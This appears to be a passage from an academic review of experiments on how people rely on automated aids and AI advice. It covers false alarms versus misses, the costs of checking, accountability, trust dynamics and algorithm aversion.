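As Meyer's argument predicts, misses did not affect compliance. After a true alert, participants with the miss-prone aid reported the failure in 0.37 seconds on average, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. Participants with the aid prone to false alarms did worse than those who had only the gauge. They took 1.69 seconds, against 0.91 seconds with no aid, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.0 against 3.0 with no aid and 2.6 with the miss-prone aid.

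The tracking results counted against independence. In the seconds before any alert or failure, participants with the aid prone to false alarms tracked the target worse than participants with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that these participants were looking at the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people come to see the aid as generally error-prone and stop distinguishing between its types of error. A miss, by contrast, may go unnoticed until much later.

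Another of their explanations, that participants read the gauge early to prepare for an alert, seems at least as good. The aid prone to false alarms gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone aid. Someone who expects an alert within seconds, and knows that she will have to check it by mental arithmetic, may start early even if she trusts the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues object that preparation should have made these participants respond quickly, but they responded slowly. The slow responses could also come from checking a second time, however. The final answers from users of the false-alarm-prone aid suggest that they did not doubt its silence much. When nothing was wrong and the aid was silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid.

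The effects separated more cleanly in Chancey and colleagues' flight experiment, where the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance on silence, and the miss rate did the reverse, as Meyer's argument predicts. In another experiment, with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, each kind of error reduced both responses, but false alarms reduced compliance more and misses reduced reliance on silence more. All of these experiments found that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance on silence. Their results differ on whether each error also affects the other response, and the tasks and comparisons vary too much to show which result is typical.

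Chancey's team also tested whether trust explains these effects. Trust linked the false-alarm rate to compliance, but the evidence favoured the view that it did not link the miss rate to reliance on silence. The team had proposed that trust affects behaviour only when a person faces a noticeable choice and runs some risk. An alert interrupts her and forces a decision, whereas silence does not. Purpose-based and process-based trust played a role only in the high-risk group, which fits the part of the proposal about risk. On this account, people can respond differently to alerts and silence without having two kinds of trust, and asking them how much they trust an alarm is a poor way to find out whether they watch for what it misses.

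### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

Studies disagree on whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Dixon and colleagues concluded that they do, because false alarms impair people's responses to both alerts and silence. But in a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid that was 95% reliable, Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt performance more than its misses did. She varied whether the aid leaned towards alerts or silence, and separately varied how readily participants reported a threat, since people might do badly with an aid that gives many false alarms only because they are more cautious about reporting a threat than the aid is. Sato and colleagues at Old Dominion left misses out of their experiment because neither performance nor trust had differed between misses and false alarms in their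 laboratory's 2018 study.

Differences in reliability may explain part of the disagreement. People have far more reason to object to an aid's usual type of error when the aid is wrong on 40% of trials, nearly always in the same way, than when it is wrong on 5%.

Some of the apparent harm from false alarms comes from how precision is calculated. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants sorted simulated alerts about attacks on a computer network into true and false ones. The alerts were 50% false for one group and 86% false for the other. ("False alarm rate" in the title means the share of alerts that are false, whereas in signal detection theory it means the share of non-events that set off an alert.) Median precision, the share of alerts judged true that really were true, was 47% lower in the group with more false alerts. But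 suppose an analyst always recognises 80% of true alerts and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. Her precision would be 80% with the first group's alerts and 39% with the second's, a drop of about half, even though her skill and attitude had not changed. Participants' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with more false alerts also took 40% longer, which this arithmetic does not explain.

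### Whether people follow the payoffs

If the purpose of a task determines which kind of accuracy people attend to, they should react to an error in proportion to what they lose by it. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students a simulated mining job with explicit payoffs. Students earned 3 minerals a second by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, the drill. A cart in a hidden window sometimes turned red to show that it was full. Sending it off while it was red earned 100 minerals, and sending it off while it was blue lost 50. A tone signalled that the cart was ready, and students had to switch windows to see it.

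Each participant had one of four versions of the tone, all with a d′ of about 2.3 but with different cutoffs. At one extreme, the tone sounded for 91% of full carts and, as a false alarm, for 15% of carts that weren't full. At the other, these rates were 67% and 3%. If participants cared about false alarms, they should have ignored more tones where false alarms were common, and if they cared about misses, they should have looked at the cart unprompted more often where misses were common.

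They did neither. Participants with either version answered about 97% of tones, and did so equally quickly. Their unprompted looks did not differ reliably either. The only clear difference was that people who heard more tones switched windows more often. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that participants attended to how often the alarm sounded, not to whether it was correct. In their computer model of the task, finding a full cart rewards whichever choice led to it, either waiting for the tone or looking unprompted. The model closely reproduced how often people switched after a tone, and less closely how often they looked unprompted. They attribute the behaviour to this simple reward structure and to the lack of any explicit penalty for checking.

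Given the payoffs, the participants look more sensible than that conclusion suggests. If a look at the cart took two seconds, they gave up 6 minerals of drilling for a chance at 100, so it was worth answering any tone that was true more than 6% of the time. In every version, the tone was right more often than not. The penalty of 50 minerals did not matter to someone who looked before pressing the key. The formula therefore recommends answering every tone, and participants could reasonably ignore the false-alarm rate. Their indifference to misses is harder to defend, because they lost 100 minerals for each full cart they overlooked. But nothing told them that they had missed a cart, so they may not have known how often the tone failed to sound.

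There is better evidence that people are insensitive to the consequences of errors in tasks where they cannot check the underlying data. Many people then use probability matching, so if 75% of alerts are true, they answer about 75% of alerts. If both errors are equally bad, they would do better to answer every alert, which would make them right 75% of the time instead of 62.5%. If ignoring a true alert is ten times as bad as answering a false one, the case for answering every alert is even stronger, but people who match probabilities still ignore a quarter of them. Allen (2024), in *Effects of Simultaneous Alarms on Resolution Heuristics*, found evidence for extending probability matching to the percentage of a system's alarms that are active, which is even less related to the consequences of an error.

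Wiczorek and Manzey likewise found that people's response rates followed how reliable they perceived the alarm to be, and could not establish that trust mediated this relationship. Perceived reliability is relevant to deciding whether to comply, but it supplies only the odds in the formula. A user also has to weigh the consequences of each kind of error.

### How far aided users fall short

Many users can also examine the case themselves. According to signal detection theory, they should then adjust their own cutoff after each message from the aid. With aid A, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a doctor should start from a cutoff of 99, lower it to 11 after an alert, and raise it to 891 after silence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should divide all three figures by 100, so that she diagnoses illness on fairly weak evidence of her own after an alert but requires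 good evidence after silence. In experiments reviewed in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), people moved their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how much this costs in accuracy. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, when the true split was 52 to 48, sometimes with an aid that was 93% reliable. The researchers compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. Take a person who is right 84% of the time alone and has no lean towards either answer. Four of the models then give the following accuracies for her and the aid together:

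- 96% if she weighs the aid's evidence and her own in the best possible way;
- 93% if she leaves every decision to the aid, as the better of the two;
- 92% if she follows the aid in 93% of their disagreements;
- 89% if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

In three experiments, people did better with the aid than without it, but their performance came closest to the two least efficient models, the last two in this example. It made little difference whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed the strength of its evidence. Bartlett later tried confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people remained highly inefficient with all of them. When she varied the aid's reliability, people wasted more of the help a good aid could give. They came nearer to the ideal with a 60% reliable aid, but only because ignoring a poor aid is close to the right strategy.

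The same thing happens with real AI classifiers. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them decide whether two faces belonged to the same person. The aided participants consistently did worse than the system alone, so they would have done better by copying its answers. This is disuse, as with the paper mill operators, although nobody refused to use the aid.

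These comparisons count a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. They show that people give too little weight to a reliable aid, but not how people would treat an aid when one kind of error is worse than the other. A border officer who overrides a face match may lower her overall accuracy and still be right to do so, if letting an impostor through is much worse than delaying an honest traveller. A researcher would have to decide how bad each mistake is before calling her disagreement an error.

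Smith and colleagues' experiment came closer to working conditions. They analysed data from 36 naval personnel who searched sonar images in four sessions over more than 24 hours awake. The participants worked without a cueing aid in one session, while alert, and with it in the other three, as they grew more tired. The aid highlighted possible targets, but it missed some real ones and flagged some harmless objects. Detection accuracy with the aid held steady as the hours passed, but people's confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their trust in the aid also fell, even though its sensitivity, its false alarms and the consequences of a missed threat stayed the same.

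## What users check while they work: accountability, effort and confidence in their own skill

The consequences of a false alarm or a miss depend on the task, but people also have their own aims while they work, such as being right, finishing quickly, saving effort or avoiding blame. Two pharmacists may see the same warning about a drug interaction, with the same danger to the patient. The one with a long queue may want to deal with it quickly, while the one who expects an inspector to read her notes has more reason to look into it before acting.

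### What a check costs

Checking an aid takes attention from other tasks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When part of the system fails, an aid names the fault. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and graphs, but each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it and then stays visible for only ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify, and the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

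In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. They generally had not looked at the readings they needed, and this tendency was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail in training. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people also made this error in two other ways. Some saw a contradictory reading and discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in. Clicking to open a display is therefore not proof that someone used the information.

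In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), participants spent more time checking an aid that carried out repairs unless they vetoed them. But they also worked under different time pressure from the comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether they checked more because the aid would act by itself. Manzey and colleagues found complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation, with all three aids they compared: one that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs and one that carried them out after confirmation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) say in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

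The trade-off amounts to a simple rule. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the aid is wrong in a way the check could reveal, and d is the probability that the check reveals such an error. L is the user's loss if she acts on the error, and c is the value of the time and attention that checking takes. In an invented example, an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, a check reveals nine errors out of ten, and the user loses 100 points if she acts on an error. The check is worth 4.5 points to her. If her manager mostly counts how many cases she finishes, she may lose only 20 points, and the check is worth 0.9. If checking takes 2 points' worth of time and attention, it is worthwhile under the first arrangement but not the second. The aid is equally accurate under both arrangements, and its errors do the same harm to anyone else they affect.

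People may skip checking an aid even if they don't trust it much. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a flight simulator with or without an automated monitor. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. The monitor announced events on the map and gauges and displayed what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and displayed a wrong instruction for 6 others. Students with the monitor knew that it could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always right.

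On average, these students missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who had no monitor. They also followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. They estimated that the monitor's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated view of its reliability cannot explain their errors. Saving effort is a better explanation. Students with the monitor responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so a student who wanted only a good total had little reason to check every instruction.

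### Making people answer for their work

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes accountability as a readiness to explain one's actions to others, whereas responsibility is an obligation to do something. Accountability raises L in the rule above because the user may have to explain an error as well as suffer its other consequences.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students in a flight simulation with an automated monitor that sometimes made mistakes. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking, and one group for nothing. They counted errors of omission, in which a student missed an event that the monitor had not announced, and errors of commission,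 in which a student followed a wrong instruction.

Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response times or tracking did not have the same benefit. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to students' failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the monitor's judgement was better than their own.

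In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% of the time for some and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were held accountable. This fits the rule, since checking helps more when the aid is wrong more often.

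Wilkins tested whether accountability affects people when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and the agent's scores, but not reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison does not isolate accountability, because people who think that nobody is recording a game may not try to play it well.

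Professional pilots responded differently from the students. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots answer for their flying every day. The link with felt accountability comes only from a post hoc analysis and may not be causal, since conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments.

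Accountability can also distract people from making the right decision. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare managers' decisions about running a business with their decisions about what to report. Managers are more accountable for reporting decisions and may try to anticipate what a third party will prefer, sometimes at the expense of making a good decision. They therefore ask whether an adviser's known accuracy rate influences the two kinds of decision differently, depending on whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm. If so, two managers could give the same accuracy figure different weight because one has to defend her choice to someone else.

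### Cheaper checks and larger rewards

Designers can also encourage checking by making it easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, defined as agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

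Earlier studies had often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that those explanations had not reduced the effort of checking enough. People can solve an easy maze about as quickly as they can check a suggested path, but in a hard maze, seeing whether a highlighted path runs into a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit. Consistent with this account, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced it. In the last experiment, the researchers adapted a method for measuring how much people will give up to avoid mental effort, and the value people placed on different explanations supported the same account.

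The Tech Policy Press article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* applies similar reasoning to workplaces, arguing that people tend to stop scrutinizing AI output and accept it routinely when time is short and managers set productivity targets. On this view, adding explanations to an AI system would probably not lead reviewers to check its output much more if they have no time to use the explanations.

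The maze experiments support the cost-benefit account, but they do not show that current AI assistants make checking easy. People can spot errors in a highlighted path by looking at it, but they often cannot spot a chatbot's errors by reading its explanation. If a chatbot summarises a court judgment and then explains its summary, the reader still has to open the judgment to check the summary. The explanation takes little effort to read, but it may have almost no chance of revealing an error. A replication with current assistants would need to record whether people consult the sources and catch errors, because people can say they value an explanation without using it to check anything.

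### Trust compared with self-confidence

People who don't rely on an aid often have to do the work themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in manual control, the pattern that Gao and Lee's model describes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) review experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in *Understanding Is Key* and note that people used even unreliable automation when they could not manage the plant by hand, as happened during faults.

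People do not always use automation more when a task gets harder. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes three experiments. In the first, people played a warehouse management game. They used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, but making the game harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, their use depended on how much workload they perceived. People may therefore need to notice that a task has become harder before they turn to an aid.

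Success or failure at a task can also affect trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked trust from one recommendation to the next. Seventy-five participants saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

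| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The two other possible combinations were too rare to analyse. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first answer was wrong (1.9 points against 1.2). When the first answer was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust more if the final answer was wrong (5.0 points against 3.7). The researchers also expected a right recommendation to raise trust more when the final answer was right, and a wrong one to lower trust more when the first answer was right, but neither difference was statistically significant.

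These small changes add up, so two people can end up trusting equally accurate aids to different degrees. Suppose the averages hold for two people whose aid is right 70% of the time. One is always wrong at first and always follows the aid. Her trust rises 1.9 points when the aid is right and falls 4.2 when it is wrong, so it hardly changes overall. The other always knows the answer and keeps to it. Her trust rises 1.2 points when the aid is right and falls 3.7 when it is wrong, which lowers it by about 11 points over 40 trials.

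Yang and colleagues call such differences biases because the aid's accuracy is the same in each comparison. The label is fair if the ratings are supposed to estimate accuracy. But if trust concerns whether an aid will help users achieve their goals, a recommendation that corrects a mistake deserves more credit than one that repeats what the user already knew. The effect of the final outcome is harder to defend, since whether a bad recommendation does harm depends partly on whether the user follows it. That effect may also have arisen because participants decided when to switch answers. They may have switched when they already trusted the aid more, so their trust had more room to fall.

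The experiment also suggests that trust and self-confidence are related. A user's own success may raise her self-confidence and reduce the credit she gives the aid for being right. Gao and Lee's equation for trust has no term for this second effect, so it may underestimate how quickly skilled people come to prefer working by hand.

### Advice from a person or a machine

Users sometimes have to choose between an aid's advice and another person's. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* gives the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that collided in mid-air in 2002. One pilot followed his automated system and descended. The other pilot's system directed him to climb, but he descended because an air traffic controller had told him to.

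Their experiment created a similar conflict. They asked 126 undergraduates to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map of past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity favoured one route, but an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. After choosing, the students rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk they perceived.

Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but they did not trust the map any more or less. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that assessing the map may have seemed like too much extra work to people who were already busy.

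These results are weak evidence that risk makes people prefer human advice. The researchers measured perceived risk and workload without varying either, and they analysed trust ratings instead of route choices. Students who took the officer seriously may have perceived more risk because of what he said. The workload ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.49, so answers to the different questions did not agree well.

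In a related experiment with 40 people, Lyons and Stokes (2012) did vary risk and found that people relied more on automation when risk was high. Both results can be true, because one concerns trust and the other behaviour. Pearson and colleagues also question whether the human adviser in that experiment was consistent from one trial to the next.

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021) also recorded choices. Its 43 participants read about driving tasks in a city, a hospital or a warehouse, and decided whether to delegate each one to an automated agent or have it done manually. Both the risk and the setting affected their decisions, but these experiments do not show that risk consistently leads people to prefer either humans or machines.

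### Railway signallers

Participants in laboratory experiments usually have little experience with the automation. Balfe and colleagues instead studied experienced signallers in four British signalling centres. There, an automated system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it. They rarely switch the system off completely, but they often set a route themselves before it can, or block it from one section of track.

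The researchers observed signallers for 90 minutes and recorded how they spent their time. They also used a questionnaire on nine aspects of trust, including reliability, competence, feedback and faith. Understanding was the strongest aspect, whereas in laboratory studies, reliability and competence had consistently come first. Some aspects of trust also differed between signallers who intervened more often and those who intervened less.

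The signallers' goal of minimising delays without watching every train helps explain this result. Because the system is very reliable, its overall record is little help in deciding when to look, but knowing how it treats late trains helps signallers anticipate a poor decision. During a pilot study, the researchers saw signallers sit up with a hand on the trackerball and watch one spot on the screen, waiting for the right moment to intervene. Reliability still matters to signallers, and they would presumably rate it differently if the system often failed.

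Balfe and colleagues give several reasons why laboratory findings may not apply to work such as signalling. Participants are often novices, some aspects of trust take longer to develop than an experiment lasts, and rewards are only a substitute for real consequences. Many experiments also only let people turn the automation on or off, while signallers can overrule a single decision. However, the signalling study cannot show whether understanding the system changed how signallers used it, because those who intervene often may learn more about the system by doing so. The laboratory experiments are better evidence that a goal can change behaviour, but the results with pilots and signallers suggest that a brief instruction or small reward will influence professionals with established habits less.

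### Effort or attention to particular properties

One could accept these findings and still doubt that goals direct attention to particular properties of an aid. People who are accountable or well paid may try harder and check everything more. In the rule for checking, this would mean a greater loss from every kind of error, whereas a specific goal would increase the loss from only some errors.

Some of the evidence fits this objection. Paying people more for correct answers in a maze gives them a reason to try harder, but it does not show that they attend to a different property. In the convoy study, students who perceived more risk rated the officer higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, so there is little sign that risk directed their attention to one of these in particular.

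The accountability experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is harder to explain by effort alone. Students who had to answer for their tracking or response times also had a reason to try hard, but only those accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with the monitor. The signallers likewise concentrated on the places where they expected to intervene.

These results show that goals can direct attention to one part of the work over another, but not that goals change which property of an aid people examine. The students in the flight simulator could check only whether the monitor's latest instruction was correct, regardless of what they were accountable for. A direct test would give all participants the same small number of clicks to view information about an aid's error record, its method or its makers' aims. Some participants would be accountable for making correct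 decisions, and others for being able to justify their decisions. If goals affect only effort, both groups should divide their clicks in the same way.

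## Factual questions, matters of taste and personal cases

The students and railway signallers did one kind of task while their incentives or habits differed. Consumer researchers and psychologists have instead varied the kind of question and recorded whether people would rather have a human or a machine answer it. If people turn to algorithms for directions and to other people for dating advice, they may be looking for a different property in each case.

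### Three contrasts

An objective task concerns measurable facts, such as how long a drive will take. A subjective task is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition, such as judging which of two job candidates would be better company. People seem to look for computing ability when the task is objective and, when it is subjective, for intuition and emotional understanding, which they expect more from humans than from machines.

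A utilitarian goal concerns what a product does, and a hedonic goal concerns what it is like to experience it. The same product can serve either goal, depending on what the user wants. One buyer wants a winter coat that keeps out the wind, and another wants one that feels good to wear. The second buyer may look for an adviser who knows what it is like to wear a coat.

A standard decision has the same right answer for everyone in the same situation, while a personalised decision should vary with the individual. When people want a personalised decision, they seem to look for an aid that pays attention to their own case.

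The contrasts often coincide, as when someone chooses a perfume, which is a subjective, hedonic and personal decision. Other tasks combine these features differently. The right dose of a drug is objective because it can be measured, but also personal because it depends on the patient's weight and kidneys. Hiring has a practical aim, although many people think it takes intuition. Somebody who wants the hottest chilli sauce in the shop has a hedonic goal, but a laboratory could measure which sauce is hottest. An experiment that compares perfume with tax advice changes all three features together, so its results cannot show which of them people respond to.

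### Objective and subjective tasks

This research grew out of work on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over algorithms that perform better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when these were worse. They cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, which found that algorithms did better than people. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people preferred the algorithm in the study's estimation and forecasting tasks.

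Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish aversion to algorithms that perform better than humans from a "softer" form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. The softer form need not be a mistake, because someone who knows nothing about two advisers' records has to guess from what kind of adviser each is.

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) argues that whether people expect an algorithm or a human expert to do better depends on the task. People regard data analysis and giving directions as very objective, and think algorithms do them better than human experts. They think the reverse about hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. Castelo and colleagues tested the idea in four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

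In one field study, researchers placed four adverts on Facebook, offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advert and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference. The study recorded behaviour outside a laboratory, which is rare in this literature. However, people who click on an advert may not take the advice, and Facebook's software affects who sees each advert, so the four audiences may have differed. Besides being less objective than financial advice, dating advice is more personal and more closely tied to pleasure.

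The other field study covered only dating. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes two adverts for algorithmic dating advice, one neutral and one that claimed studies had shown objective data to be the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second. Castelo and colleagues conclude that people can come to see a task as more objective and will then accept an algorithm more readily. But the second advert also claimed that the method works, and readers may have responded to this performance information without changing their view of dating.

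An experiment on predicting a stock index avoids both problems. The researchers described the task as objective to some participants, saying that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and as subjective to others, saying that feelings and intuition drive prices. Some participants also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. Participants who had not read this scored 0.41 on a measure of reliance when given the objective description and 0.22 when given the subjective one. Among those who had read it, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36, and the effect of the description disappeared.

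This is the best evidence in the series that people look for a particular property, because the researchers varied the property as well as the task. Hearing about an algorithm's emotional abilities made a large difference to people who thought they needed intuition and almost none to people who thought they needed arithmetic. It is less clear that the first group was right to care, since an algorithm that can compose music may be no better at predicting share prices.

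More recent work gives some reason to doubt that describing a system as human-like changes people's views much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared how people's views shifted after they read descriptions of language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. Only one comparison, about language models and teachers' competence, gave even weak evidence of an effect. These results do not directly contradict the stock index experiment, because human-like wording differs from a list of things a system can do, and several comparisons for recommendation systems were inconclusive.

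Everyday behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use algorithms for subjective tasks. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that hundreds of millions of people use music streaming services that promote their algorithmic recommendations, and that millions of Americans use dating websites that find potential partners by algorithm. Familiarity may partly explain this, as Castelo and colleagues also found that people rely more on algorithms they already know. Listeners can also use a streaming service without preferring algorithms to people, because few have a knowledgeable friend who will choose songs for them all day.

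### Practical and pleasurable goals

Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, changed the goal instead of the task. They propose a "word-of-machine effect", in which people prefer recommendations from AI when practical qualities matter most to them, and from humans when pleasure does. They attribute this to a widespread belief that AI is more competent than humans at advising on practical qualities and less competent on sensory ones. Over 3,000 people took part in their studies.

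In one study, participants chose a property to invest in. Those led to think in practical terms chose the property picked by an estate agent's "proprietary algorithm" 60% of the time, according to an account by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. Those led to think about how much fun it would be to live there chose the algorithm's pick only 24% of the time and the human agent's suggestion 76% of the time. The change of goal therefore moved about a third of the choices from one source to the other. Because both groups were choosing a home, this is much closer to a test of task purpose than a comparison of dating with finance. The practical group's preference for the algorithm was modest, and weaker than the other group's preference for the human agent.

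A second study, described in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020), used a questionnaire that asked participants to imagine buying a winter coat and rate the importance of features such as breathability and type of fabric. Preference for an AI assistant over a human one rose with the value people placed on practical features and fell with the value they placed on sensory features. The researchers did not assign the goals, so this pattern could arise because people who care about breathability also tend to like technology.

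The cake study, for which Melnick (2020) quotes the researchers' description in *Word-of-machine effect with recommendation engines*, looked at what people believe about each source. The researchers told 144 people on the University of Virginia campus that they were testing recipes for a local bakery. An AI chocolatier had supposedly selected the ingredients for one chocolate cake, and a human had selected those for the other. Each participant ate one of the two cakes, which were identical. They rated the AI's cake as less tasty but healthier. A general dislike of AI should have lowered both ratings, so the result suggests that people have separate expectations about separate properties, and that these expectations can influence even what they taste.

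Longoni and Cian also found that people with a practical goal preferred a human to AI when they wanted a recommendation matched to their own unique preferences. People with a hedonic goal preferred a human whether or not they wanted this. People therefore seem to prefer AI for practical goals, such as choosing a warm coat, only when they believe that one answer will suit everyone.

In another study, an AI narrowed down a set of chocolate bars and a human chocolatier made the final recommendation. People with a hedonic goal accepted this joint recommendation as readily as a purely human one. So AI's involvement does not by itself put people off, provided that someone with the ability the AI lacks makes the final recommendation. The result does not show whether the chocolatier improved the choice, or whether people would notice if the human's role was a formality.

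The last studies tried to weaken the belief directly. In one, 299 people read about a recipe app with a chatbot chef. The chatbot acknowledged that some people doubt an AI can recommend food, and asked users to consider that it might be good at things they did not expect. People then viewed its recommendations more favourably, even when they were thinking about taste and aroma. This is consistent with the preference resting on a belief about ability, though some participants may just have given the answer the chatbot had asked for.

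Longoni and Cian stress that the belief need not be true. They point out that AI selects flower arrangements for the retailer 1-800-Flowers and creates flavours for companies such as McCormick and Coca-Cola. These cases show that companies use AI for sensory work, but not that it does the work as well as people do. A system that has never tasted anything might still predict very well what a customer will enjoy, if it has records of what similar customers enjoyed. The customer would then do better to judge the system by how well it predicts than by whether it can taste.

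### Capability and personalisation

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues try to explain these results with one rule, which they call the capability–personalization framework. According to this framework, people prefer AI to a human if they think both that AI is more capable than humans in the context and that the decision does not need to be personalised. Otherwise, they prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer. An AI system may identify it from images more accurately than doctors, but patients often still prefer a doctor because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their own circumstances.

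The researchers tested the framework in a meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants. They sorted decision contexts into four groups and calculated the average preference in each as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means people preferred AI. The table gives two of the checks on the main result. One divided the contexts at the median ratings of capability and personalisation, and the other left out eight outliers.

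| Perceived AI capability | Perceived need for personalisation | d, split at the medians | d, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 |

Only the group with high capability and low need for personalisation has a positive average, as the framework predicts, and its preference for AI is small. If responses follow normal curves, a d of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 56% of the time. Results also vary a great deal between studies. With the median split, 80% of new studies in this group should fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a researcher who chose an ideal task for AI could still easily find a preference for humans. The four groups in that analysis together include 150 samples and about 38,000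 people, well below the headline number of participants.

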